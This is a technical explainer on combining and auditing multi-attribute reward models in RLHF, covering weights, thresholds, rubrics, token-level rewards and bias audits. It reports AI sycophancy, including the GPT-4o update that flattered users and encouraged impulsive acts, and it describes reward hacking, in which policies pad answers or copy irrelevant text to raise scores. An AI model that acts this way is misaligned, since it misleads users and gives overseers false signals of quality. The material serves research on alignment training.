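A reward model can give more detail than a better-or-worse label. It can score how much better an answer is, score qualities such as helpfulness and safety separately, and score individual sentences instead of whole answers. Developers can then change how they combine the scores without collecting new labels. In experiments, this often changed the policy's behavior, but other qualities tended to change with it, and sometimes changing a score's weight had almost no effect.

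### Graded scores and separate scores

The score gap in an ordinary reward model reflects how reliably labelers choose one answer over another, not how strongly they prefer it. If every labeler finds the same answer slightly better, the gap can grow as large as for an answer that they all find far better. Meta's developers dealt with this in *Llama 2* (2023) by asking labelers to rate each difference on a four-point scale, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". They then put a margin $m$ into the reward model's loss, large for clear differences and small for slight ones:

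$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big).$$

If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, a margin of 1 raises the loss from about 0.31 to about 0.69, so training pushes the scores further apart. The margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference.

Meta also trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because a single model may struggle when the two conflict. The benefit was uneven. On pairs that tested helpfulness, the helpfulness model ranked 63.2% correctly and the safety model 56.2%. On pairs that tested safety, the safety model was ahead by only 64.5% to 62.8%. (A *multi-attribute reward model* produces several such scores from one network.)

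### Weights and thresholds

Suppose a user asks how to remove a wasp nest from above the front door, and two reward models score three possible answers from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Equal weights | 70% helpfulness, 30% safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for a strong insecticide, no precautions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Main steps, with precautions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
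| Advice to call a pest controller | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The same labels and reward models can lead to different answers, depending on how the developer combines the scores. Putting equal weights on helpfulness and safety selects the advice to call a pest controller. Putting 70% of the weight on helpfulness selects the insecticide instructions. If the developer first discards every answer with a safety score below 0.15, the most helpful one left is the main steps with precautions.

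No choice of weights would rank the main steps first. The insecticide instructions rank first when helpfulness has more than about 53% of the weight, and the recommendation to call a pest controller ranks first when helpfulness has less. A weighted sum can't set a minimum level of safety, because a large enough gain in one quality makes up for any loss in another. Averaging scores over many answers causes the same problem. A policy that gives the insecticide instructions half the time and recommends a pest controller the other half averages 0.55 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety. Those averages are slightly better than the scores for always giving the main steps, but half the users get dangerous instructions.

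*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) explains that maximizing a weighted sum with positive weights leads to a policy that can't improve on one quality without losing on another. However, an option can have this property without maximizing any such sum. In the example, neither of the other answers beats the main steps on both qualities, yet no weighted sum selects the main steps.

Llama 2's developers combined their two scores with a rule of the second kind:

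$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}}(x,y) & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_{\text{safety}}(x,y) < 0.15,\\ R_{\text{help}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Without a safety tag on the wasp question, the three answers would get 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, so the answer with the main steps would score highest. With a tag, only safety would count, and the pest controller answer would score highest at 0.9. The rule depends on accurate safety scores. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. On an untagged prompt, the rule would score the other 45% on helpfulness alone.

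### Putting the scores on one scale

Separately trained reward models can produce scores on different scales, so the weights may not reflect how much each score counts. If safety scores varied ten times as much as helpfulness scores, equal weights would in effect count safety ten times as heavily. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes a case in which one of two rewards influenced a language model's training about ten times as strongly as the other. The usual remedy is to standardize each score before adding them, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

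Every way of rescaling scores has a drawback. *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) points out that replacing scores with ranks discards the size of the differences, that rescaling them to between 0 and 1 is sensitive to outliers, and that means and standard deviations measured in advance may not suit new data. Policy drift would cause this last problem.

Standardizing scores within a small group of answers avoids relying on outdated statistics but can exaggerate trivial differences. In a group of two answers, safety scores of 0.98 and 0.99 become −1 and 1, just as scores of 0.1 and 0.9 do.

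The evidence on standardizing rewards is mixed. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a study of image generators, training on a preference score alone made images less faithful to the prompt, and training on a checklist of prompt details alone lowered the preference score. Standardizing both and training on the sum improved faithfulness by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%. But *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports that correctness counted no more than redundancy once both were standardized, so the model stopped prioritizing correct answers.

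These results are consistent with each other if standardizing scores removes every difference in their influence, including differences the developer wants. The developer then has to restore those. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this by adding prompt-dependent rules and a veto against reward hacking to its standardized scores.

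### Scores for parts of an answer

A single score for a long answer doesn't show the policy which sentence was wrong. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained three reward models for answers to factual questions. One scored every clause for relevance and repetition, one scored every sentence for factual errors, and one scored the whole answer for completeness. The policy received each reward at the end of the passage it concerned. Before the KL penalty, the reward for the token at position $t$ was

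$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j w_k\, R_k(x,y,j)\,\mathbb{1}\big[t = T_{k,j}\big],$$

where $R_k(x,y,j)$ is reward model $k$'s score for segment $j$, $w_k$ is the model's weight, and $T_{k,j}$ is the position where the segment ends.

Marking the errors in one answer took a worker about six minutes per question, roughly the same time as comparing answers in pairs. The narrower judgments were easier to learn. The completeness model ranked 70.9% of pairs correctly, while a reward model trained on overall preferences was 57.2% accurate on its own task.

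On 200 test questions, people found the resulting policy's answers more complete than those from ordinary RLHF in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They found its answers better overall in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Because this policy was scored on separate qualities and over smaller segments, the comparison doesn't show which of the two helped. A second experiment by Wu and colleagues tests segment size alone. They trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text, using the same toxicity scorer either once per answer or after every sentence. Toxicity, measured as the worst of four samples per prompt, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one score per answer and to 0.081 with one per sentence. Scoring every sentence also kept the text more fluent, but the scorer has to run once per sentence.

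Later work supports applying rewards to specific tokens. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) uses several rewards and assigns each one mainly to the tokens it concerns, instead of giving every token the sum. This method had the best average results on all three tasks and with all six language models tested. A close competitor calculated each reward's training signal the same way and differed only in how it spread the signal over the tokens, so the improvement came from how the rewards were assigned to tokens.

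### Does changing a weight change the policy?

Wu and colleagues trained three versions of their question-answering policy that differed only in the weight on relevance. They measured the results with the same reward models.

| Weight on relevance | Clauses without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 75 |
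| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 110 |

Increasing the weight on relevance made answers more relevant, as intended, but also shorter, less complete and less accurate. The same pattern appeared in 24 of 30 examples checked by hand.

A rough calculation suggests that the relevance weight determines whether copying extra material increases the policy's reward. Suppose each reward model gives 1 for a good segment and −1 for a bad one, and the policy copies a true but irrelevant sentence from its source material. With a factuality weight of 0.5, the sentence adds 0.5 to the reward. If it has two irrelevant clauses, it also loses twice the relevance weight. The total is +0.1 when that weight is 0.2, −0.1 when it is 0.3, and −0.3 when it is 0.4. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, the average answer length grew from 102 to 179, and the policy copied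 large parts of its sources.

A weight can also have almost no effect. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to solve math problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within the limit. Lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult math competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised it. Errors by a learned reward model can't explain the weak effect, because automatic checks supplied both rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that the policy learned to shorten its answers first, whatever the weight, because that is much easier than solving harder problems.

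Changing the rule worked better than changing the weight. When the policy received the length reward only for correct answers, its accuracy on AIME was 57.7%, compared with 53.1% under the original rule and 55.4% before training. Overlong answers rose from 0.2% under the original rule to 12.3%, still far below the 85.6% before training. Under the new rule, lowering the weight also steadily increased the share of overlong answers, so the weight could be used to control length. *What Broke & Why* reports a similar result for a search agent. When the rewards were simply added together, the agent collected secondary rewards while its accuracy fell. Giving those rewards only for correct answers solved the problem.

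The training algorithm can also erase distinctions between rewards. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples several answers to a prompt and standardizes their total rewards. With two answers and two rewards worth 1 each, totals of 0 and 1 become −0.71 and 0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2. The policy then learns no more from an answer that earns both rewards than from one that earns a single reward. If only one reward differs among the answers, its weight cancels out.

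GDPO, a method from Liu, Dong and colleagues, standardizes the rewards separately before adding them, so an answer that earns both rewards gets 1.41. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, GDPO raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%. But GDPO doesn't make the weights reliable, because the weight on length had as little effect under GDPO as under GRPO.

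### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, is a well-known failure of balance. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, pleasing users even when this was bad for them. It validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on many reward signals, whose relative weights shape the models' behavior. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been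 holding sycophancy in check".

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose, for example, that the existing rewards score an honest reply 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, and that each of two changes shifts the balance by 0.2 points toward flattery. The honest reply still scores 0.1 points higher after either change alone, but the flattering reply scores 0.1 points higher after both, so testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the problem.

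OpenAI's other checks missed the sycophancy too. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial was weak evidence because, much like the new reward, it measured whether users liked the answers.

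The case supports the idea that an added reward can have unintended effects on behavior. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs signal itself. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and did not report the reward weights or describe a training run without the new signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases.

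### Editing a rubric

Developers can change a reward by editing the judge's rubric, for example by adding a criterion that medical answers should explain when to see a doctor. They can also start from general principles that guide the choice of criteria for each prompt, as in systems described in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026).

Writing a rubric for each question seems to matter. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. Rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria written for each question worked better than a fixed list of general rules, such as being concise and correct. In a further experiment, they measured performance on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that uses rubrics written by physicians.

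| Basis for the judge's reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement over a plain rating came from giving the judge a reference answer. Turning that answer into a rubric added only about another 4 points. The test also used rubrics for grading, which gave the rubric method some advantage.

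In all these rubric runs, the judge read the criteria and gave one overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues also tried checking each criterion separately and adding up fixed weights, such as 1.0 for essential points and 0.3 for optional ones. This method gives the developer more control and makes the score easier to interpret, but it did slightly worse overall, and the weights were hard to tune.

Another way to combine criteria is to estimate their importance from data. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) borrows a model from educational testing, in which some questions reveal more about a student's ability than others. Compared with standard training, the method raised the average criterion score by 1.7 points, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on the hardest medical and science criteria. But it assumes that all criteria indicate the same underlying quality.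 This assumption fits a list of facts a good answer should contain better than it fits helpfulness and safety, where the developer has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

Rubrics work best on qualities they describe explicitly. In *Autorubric* (2026), a policy trained on instruction-following rubrics met every criterion on 30 of 81 test prompts, up from 21. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while some factual criteria remained unmet. Answers also became 33% shorter.

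Rubrics that mainly reward the presence of information can instead make answers longer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that training on such rubrics made answers more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. Strong AI judges preferred the trained model when they graded with the rubric, and the original model when they graded without it. More complete answers tended to be longer and make more claims, a link that Wu and colleagues had also found with trained reward models.

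The judge also has to apply the criteria correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues used three stronger models to check criteria that the policy had newly learned to satisfy, according to its judge. With GPT-4o-mini as judge on medical questions, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the judges' mistaken approvals overall, a criterion had several required parts and the judge accepted an answer that left one out. Splitting these into separate criteria, one for each part, might help. A developer can also revise the criteria during training, as Li and colleagues do in EvoRS.

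### Steering a model without retraining it

All these methods require new training after each change. A reward model that scores individual tokens can instead steer a finished policy as it writes. At each step, the developer adjusts the base model's probability for the next token:

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k\, r_k(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

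Suppose the base model begins its advice on wasps with "Spray" 60% of the time and with "Wear", as in "Wear protective clothing", 40% of the time. A safety model scores "Wear" 1 point higher. With $\beta = 1$, a safety weight of 1 raises the probability of "Wear" to 64%, and a weight of 2 raises it to 83%. A user could change the weight between answers.

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) uses one token-level reward model for each quality. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) instead train a single reward model that takes the desired mix of qualities as an input, so only one extra model runs. *UniARM* reports better tradeoffs between qualities than earlier methods. Public reward models labeled its training pairs, so their errors carry over to the steering.

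Token-level scores are also harder to learn than scores for whole answers because each score has to reflect the likely rest of the answer. Swamy and colleagues made the same point about implicit reward models. And because the method adds up weighted scores, it can't guarantee a minimum level of safety, which is also true of a weighted sum for whole answers.

### What direct preference training can do

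Some of this control doesn't require an explicit reward model. If labelers judge helpfulness and safety separately, a developer can train one DPO policy on each set of labels and combine the two. Suppose policy $\pi_k$ is optimal for reward $r_k$ under the KL-penalized objective, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. Then

$$\prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{w_k} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)\Big),$$

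which is the optimal policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. *Which Preferences to Train On?* describes two practical versions. MOD mixes the policies' next-token probabilities, while Rewarded Soup averages the parameters of their networks. Both only approximate the formula, but they save a lot of training. With three qualities and weights in steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible combinations. Training a policy for each would take 66 runs, while mixing takes three.

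Direct training can also work at the token level. *TokenRatio* (2026) does this using only comparisons of whole answers. *TGDPO* (2025) adds token-level rewards to a DPO-style loss, but it needs an existing reward model to supply them.

Separate control over helpfulness and safety therefore depends more on separate labels than on an explicit reward model. If labelers record only an overall preference, neither kind of training can reliably recover how much of it was due to safety. An explicit reward model has a clearer advantage in letting a developer apply any rule to its scores, including a threshold, whereas mixing policies only approximates weighted sums. A developer who prefers DPO can still use such a rule by running online DPO with labels from Llama 2's formula, but must train again after every change to the rule.

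## What can an audit of the reward model show?

An audit can reveal which answers a reward model overrates before anyone trains a policy on it. Nathan Lambert argued for such audits in *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an early 2024 essay in his newsletter Interconnects. To find out whether a language model favors one political view, a tester has to write prompts, sample answers and interpret them. A reward model scores any text directly, so the tester can write two answers that differ only in viewpoint and compare their scores.

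Lambert also showed how odd the scores can be. He gave a public reward model a simple sentence, adding one word at a time. These are some of the results:

| Text so far | Score |
|---|---|
| I love to | 2.17 |
| I love to walk | −0.39 |
| I love to walk the dog | 2.31 |
| I love to walk the dog, what | −0.20 |
| I love to walk the dog, what do you | 2.38 |
| I love to walk the dog, what do you like? | 1.30 |

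The highest score went to a question that breaks off before its main verb. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 1.08 between the last two rows means about 75% of labelers would choose the broken-off version. But reward models learn from complete answers, so odd scores for fragments don't show that the scores for complete answers are wrong. Odd fragment scores matter mainly when a policy hits its length limit mid-sentence. Lambert notes that developers often penalize these cut-off answers during reinforcement learning because their rewards vary wildly.

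Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, give two more reasons to examine the reward directly. First, a policy's bad behavior often doesn't reveal whether the reward was wrong or the training failed. Second, they expect goals to be simpler than the means of reaching them. A passenger may be unable to predict a driver's turns but still know that the car will arrive at the airport. The second reason is weaker for language models, where the reward model can be as large and as hard to interpret as the policy.

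### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a reward model overrates jargon. Comparing ordinary answers with and without jargon isn't enough, because the ones with jargon may also be longer or more accurate. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, isolated the feature as follows:

1. Take a question and an answer.
2. Have a language model rewrite the answer with more jargon, keeping everything else the same.
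3. Have it rewrite the result without the jargon. Both versions now come from the rewriter, so its quirks affect both.
4. Score the two versions with the reward model.
5. Ask three people which version they prefer, and take the majority vote.

Let $\Delta_i$ be the score of the version with the feature minus the score of the version without it, and let $H_i$ be 1 if people preferred the version with the feature and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ pairs, the test gives two measures:

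$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big|\mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0] - H_i\big|.$$

Skew is how often the feature raises the score, and miscalibration is how often the reward model disagrees with people. An auditor needs both measures because people and the reward model can have the same skew and still disagree on many pairs. For example, if each chooses the flattering version in 50 of 100 pairs, but their choices overlap only by chance, they disagree on about 50 pairs.

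Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, respond to length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using 100 questions for each feature. Lists raised the score in 89.5% of pairs, and extra length raised it in 60.1%. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

Lists had the largest skew but were the least worrying feature, because people liked them almost as much as the reward models did. The two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than chance. A high skew therefore doesn't prove a flaw unless it is compared with human judgments.

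LLM judges were also biased. Three from 2024 and 2025 chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the preference dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, labelers had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can lower its loss by learning such patterns. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices but +0.36 with a reward model's. The imbalance for jargon is slight, though, so it may not fully explain why the models did so badly on that feature.

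*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) combines changes in style with changes in correctness. In one example, a correct answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66.

The benchmark has correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. On "hard" pairs, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. The reward model with the highest overall accuracy ranked 89.0% of easy pairs correctly, where style favors the correct answer, and 74.7% of pairs with matching styles. On hard pairs it managed only 46.6%. (In a comparison on four datasets, implicit reward models did slightly better than explicit ones trained on the same data, unlike in most of the comparisons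 described earlier.)

### Correcting the biases

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs and some ordinary ones. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on a general benchmark barely changed.

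Nearly all the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Disagreement fell by 3.4 points for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection. The new pairs always put the feature in the losing answer, so a reward model trained on them learns to score it lower even where people like it. With only 100 test pairs per feature, chance could also explain changes this small.

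A developer can also edit a finished reward model without retraining it. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, change only the final layer, which computes the score as $r = w \cdot h + b$ from the internal representation $h$ of the answer. The method first finds the direction $c$ in which the representation changes as, for example, answers get longer. It then removes some of the final layer's sensitivity to that direction:

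$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot c}{c \cdot c}\,c.$$

With $w = (2, 1)$ and $c = (0, 1)$, setting $\lambda = 1$ gives $w' = (2, 0)$. A change along $c$ that used to add 1 point now adds nothing. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it adds half a point. Longer answers are sometimes better, so removing this sensitivity can also remove useful information. BiasReducer therefore limits how much each edit may reduce accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs.

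The method prepares edits for features such as length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. For a new set of answers, it picks the edits for the features that most influence the scores, without needing new preference labels. Across five reward models, the edits raised average accuracy by 8.3 percentage points on *RM-Bench*'s hard pairs, 18.0 on a set of human preferences that conflict with style, and 6.9 on a benchmark of judge biases. The better of two retraining methods raised it by 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points on the same three tests.

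Accuracy on hard pairs alone can't show whether a reward model's bias toward elaborate style has been removed or reversed. The incorrect answer in these pairs always has the more elaborate style, so a model that penalized length and formatting would also do well. One model in *RM-Bench* was 69.4% accurate on hard pairs but only 57.5% accurate on easy ones, which suggests that it overrates short, plain answers.

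Some biases may also resist this kind of edit. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five strong reward models still had biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence, despite earlier work on these problems. It also found biases toward the styles of particular language models and toward answers in certain positions. Simple linear edits reduced some of these biases, but others were too complex for this method.

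### Looking for unexpected preferences

Testing features chosen in advance can only find biases the auditor thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead generates possible explanations for the scores of existing answers and tests each one by editing the answers. From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, it identified six candidate biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty stated in numbers. Training on pairs that targeted such biases made three reward models more robust.

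An auditor can check every possible answer when answers are very short. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

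Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different results. The Gemma-based model scored words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope" highest, and slurs and words about violence lowest. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, and most of its lowest-scoring tokens were code fragments. Both also scored some words for minority groups, such as "blacks" and "homosexuals", very low. Christian, Kirk and colleagues suggest that these words appear mostly in unsafe or rejected answers in the training data, so the models learned to give the words themselves low scores.

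Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones in the search. For the question about the "worst thing ever", this remained true in eight of the ten models after accounting for whether a word was positive or negative. A word's frequency shouldn't matter here, so the effect may come from the language model each reward model was built on, which learned to predict common words.

However, one-word answers are unusual, and a low score for "homosexuals" as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is doesn't show how the model would score a paragraph about gay people. A feature-change test could check this by changing only the group that a longer answer mentions.

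*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traced some of these differences to the underlying language models. Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The language models themselves showed the same difference before any reward model training.

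They then trained reward models from both families on the same preference pairs with the same settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the difference narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Closing it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even that didn't close the gap between either family and Qwen, a third family. The preference data therefore don't fully determine a reward model's values. The starting network also matters, as it did in Malik and colleagues' training experiments.

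### Does a flaw in the reward model reach the policy?

*RM-Bench* offers some evidence that auditing a reward model can help predict how much a policy trained on it will depend on style. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, with the four policies trained on them using the same prompts and settings. They measured each policy's dependence on style by how much its score on a chat benchmark changed when the benchmark corrected for length and formatting. Reward models with higher accuracy on hard chat pairs tended to produce policies that depended less on style.

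Four reward models are too few to establish a general relationship. Even if there were no link, four points would line up in perfect order by chance one time in 24. The paper reports no correlation coefficient for this result. It reports a coefficient of 0.55 between benchmark accuracy and policy performance on math, code and safety tasks, but the $p$-value is 0.07 and the result doesn't concern style.

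A more direct test is to change a reward model's bias and then train a policy on the edited model. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained one policy on a reward model and another on the same model after BiasReducer had edited it. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the policies' answers from 1 to 10.

| Policy | Training reward | Quality | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
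| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training on the original reward model made both policies wordier and more sycophantic. Training on the edited one made both less sycophantic than they were before training, and their quality was as good as or better than with the original. Only the reward model's final layer differed between the runs, so this is good evidence that biases in the reward reached the policies. But the experiment covers only one reward model, the one that editing improved most on the style-conflict test.

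A flaw in a reward model doesn't always carry over. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward model for a small grid world in which an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal block. The agent covers the block when it reaches it, so the reward model learned the shortcut of giving about 1 point whenever no block was visible. The researchers confirmed this by removing the block from the image, which produced a score near 1 although the agent hadn't reached the goal.

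They then moved the reward model to a world with two goal blocks, where one always stays visible. Its scores were wrong almost everywhere, at about 0 on a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. Yet policies trained on it did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, probably because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one. The flaw would be disastrous in a world where the agent could destroy the blocks.

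Whether an error in the reward model harms the policy also depends on the policy itself and the training run. Shang and colleagues' work implies that an error in scoring certain answers may do no harm if the policy never writes them. A strong KL penalty or a short run gives the policy less opportunity to exploit an error, and other rewards may offset it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which studies errors that come from the labelers' own state, adds that their effect depends on how rewards vary across the policy's answers. The size of that effect in real RLHF systems is still unknown.

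A policy can also become biased without a biased reward model. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) found that training on a biased reward model made two previously clean policies more biased, but it also found that bias could grow under an unbiased reward model if the policy's biased answers tended to be its better ones. A developer therefore has to test the trained policy even if the reward model passes its audit.

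### Using a reward model to audit a policy

A reward model can help with that test by scoring the trained policy's answers. But if the policy trained on the same reward model, a high score is weak evidence of quality, because training also favored answers that the reward model overrates.

In the earlier case of normally distributed errors independent of quality, only half of any gain in score was real. If training raised the average score by 2 points, the real improvement would be about 1 point, and a second scorer with unrelated errors would show a gain of about that size. If half of the first scorer's error carried over to the second, the second would show a gain of 1.5 points. A scorer with the same errors would show the full 2 points, so the audit would not detect that part of the gain was error.

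Reward models with different networks can still make the same errors. In the length example, two reward models of different sizes could both learn that longer is better from the same short answers, and both would overrate a 300-word answer. Training a new scorer on new comparisons of the current policy's answers, which include long ones, can reveal the problem.

Public reward models often share training data. According to Bharadwaj and colleagues, many of the best open ones use the Skywork collection, so two models from different developers may have been trained on the same labels. They may also start from the same language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues' results suggest that two Llama-based reward models could both rank "freedom" above "love" because of Llama's pretraining, even if their preference data didn't overlap. A reward model built on another family would inherit different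 values, though not necessarily better ones.

An LLM judge does not rely on the reward model's training pairs, but it may share the reward model's biases. The judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose sycophantic answers much more often than people did. Such a judge could approve a policy that had become more sycophantic in training.

Scorers use different scales, so a developer has to adjust for this before comparing their results. One way is to score answers from both the original and the trained policy, then divide each scorer's average gain by the spread of its scores for the original policy's answers. If the gain is large on the training reward model and close to zero on a fresh scorer, people should check the answers on which the two differ most. The fresh scorer is useful for this only until the policy trains on its scores or the developer repeatedly picks the version it scores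 highest, because its errors then start to influence the policy too.

Agreement between the scorers is harder to interpret, because both may have learned the same mistake from people. If labelers reward flattery, a fresh scorer trained on their choices will reward it too. The user trial before the GPT-4o update had a similar weakness. To detect this kind of mistake, a developer needs a test that doesn't depend on what people like, such as checking whether the policy still corrects a user who states something false.
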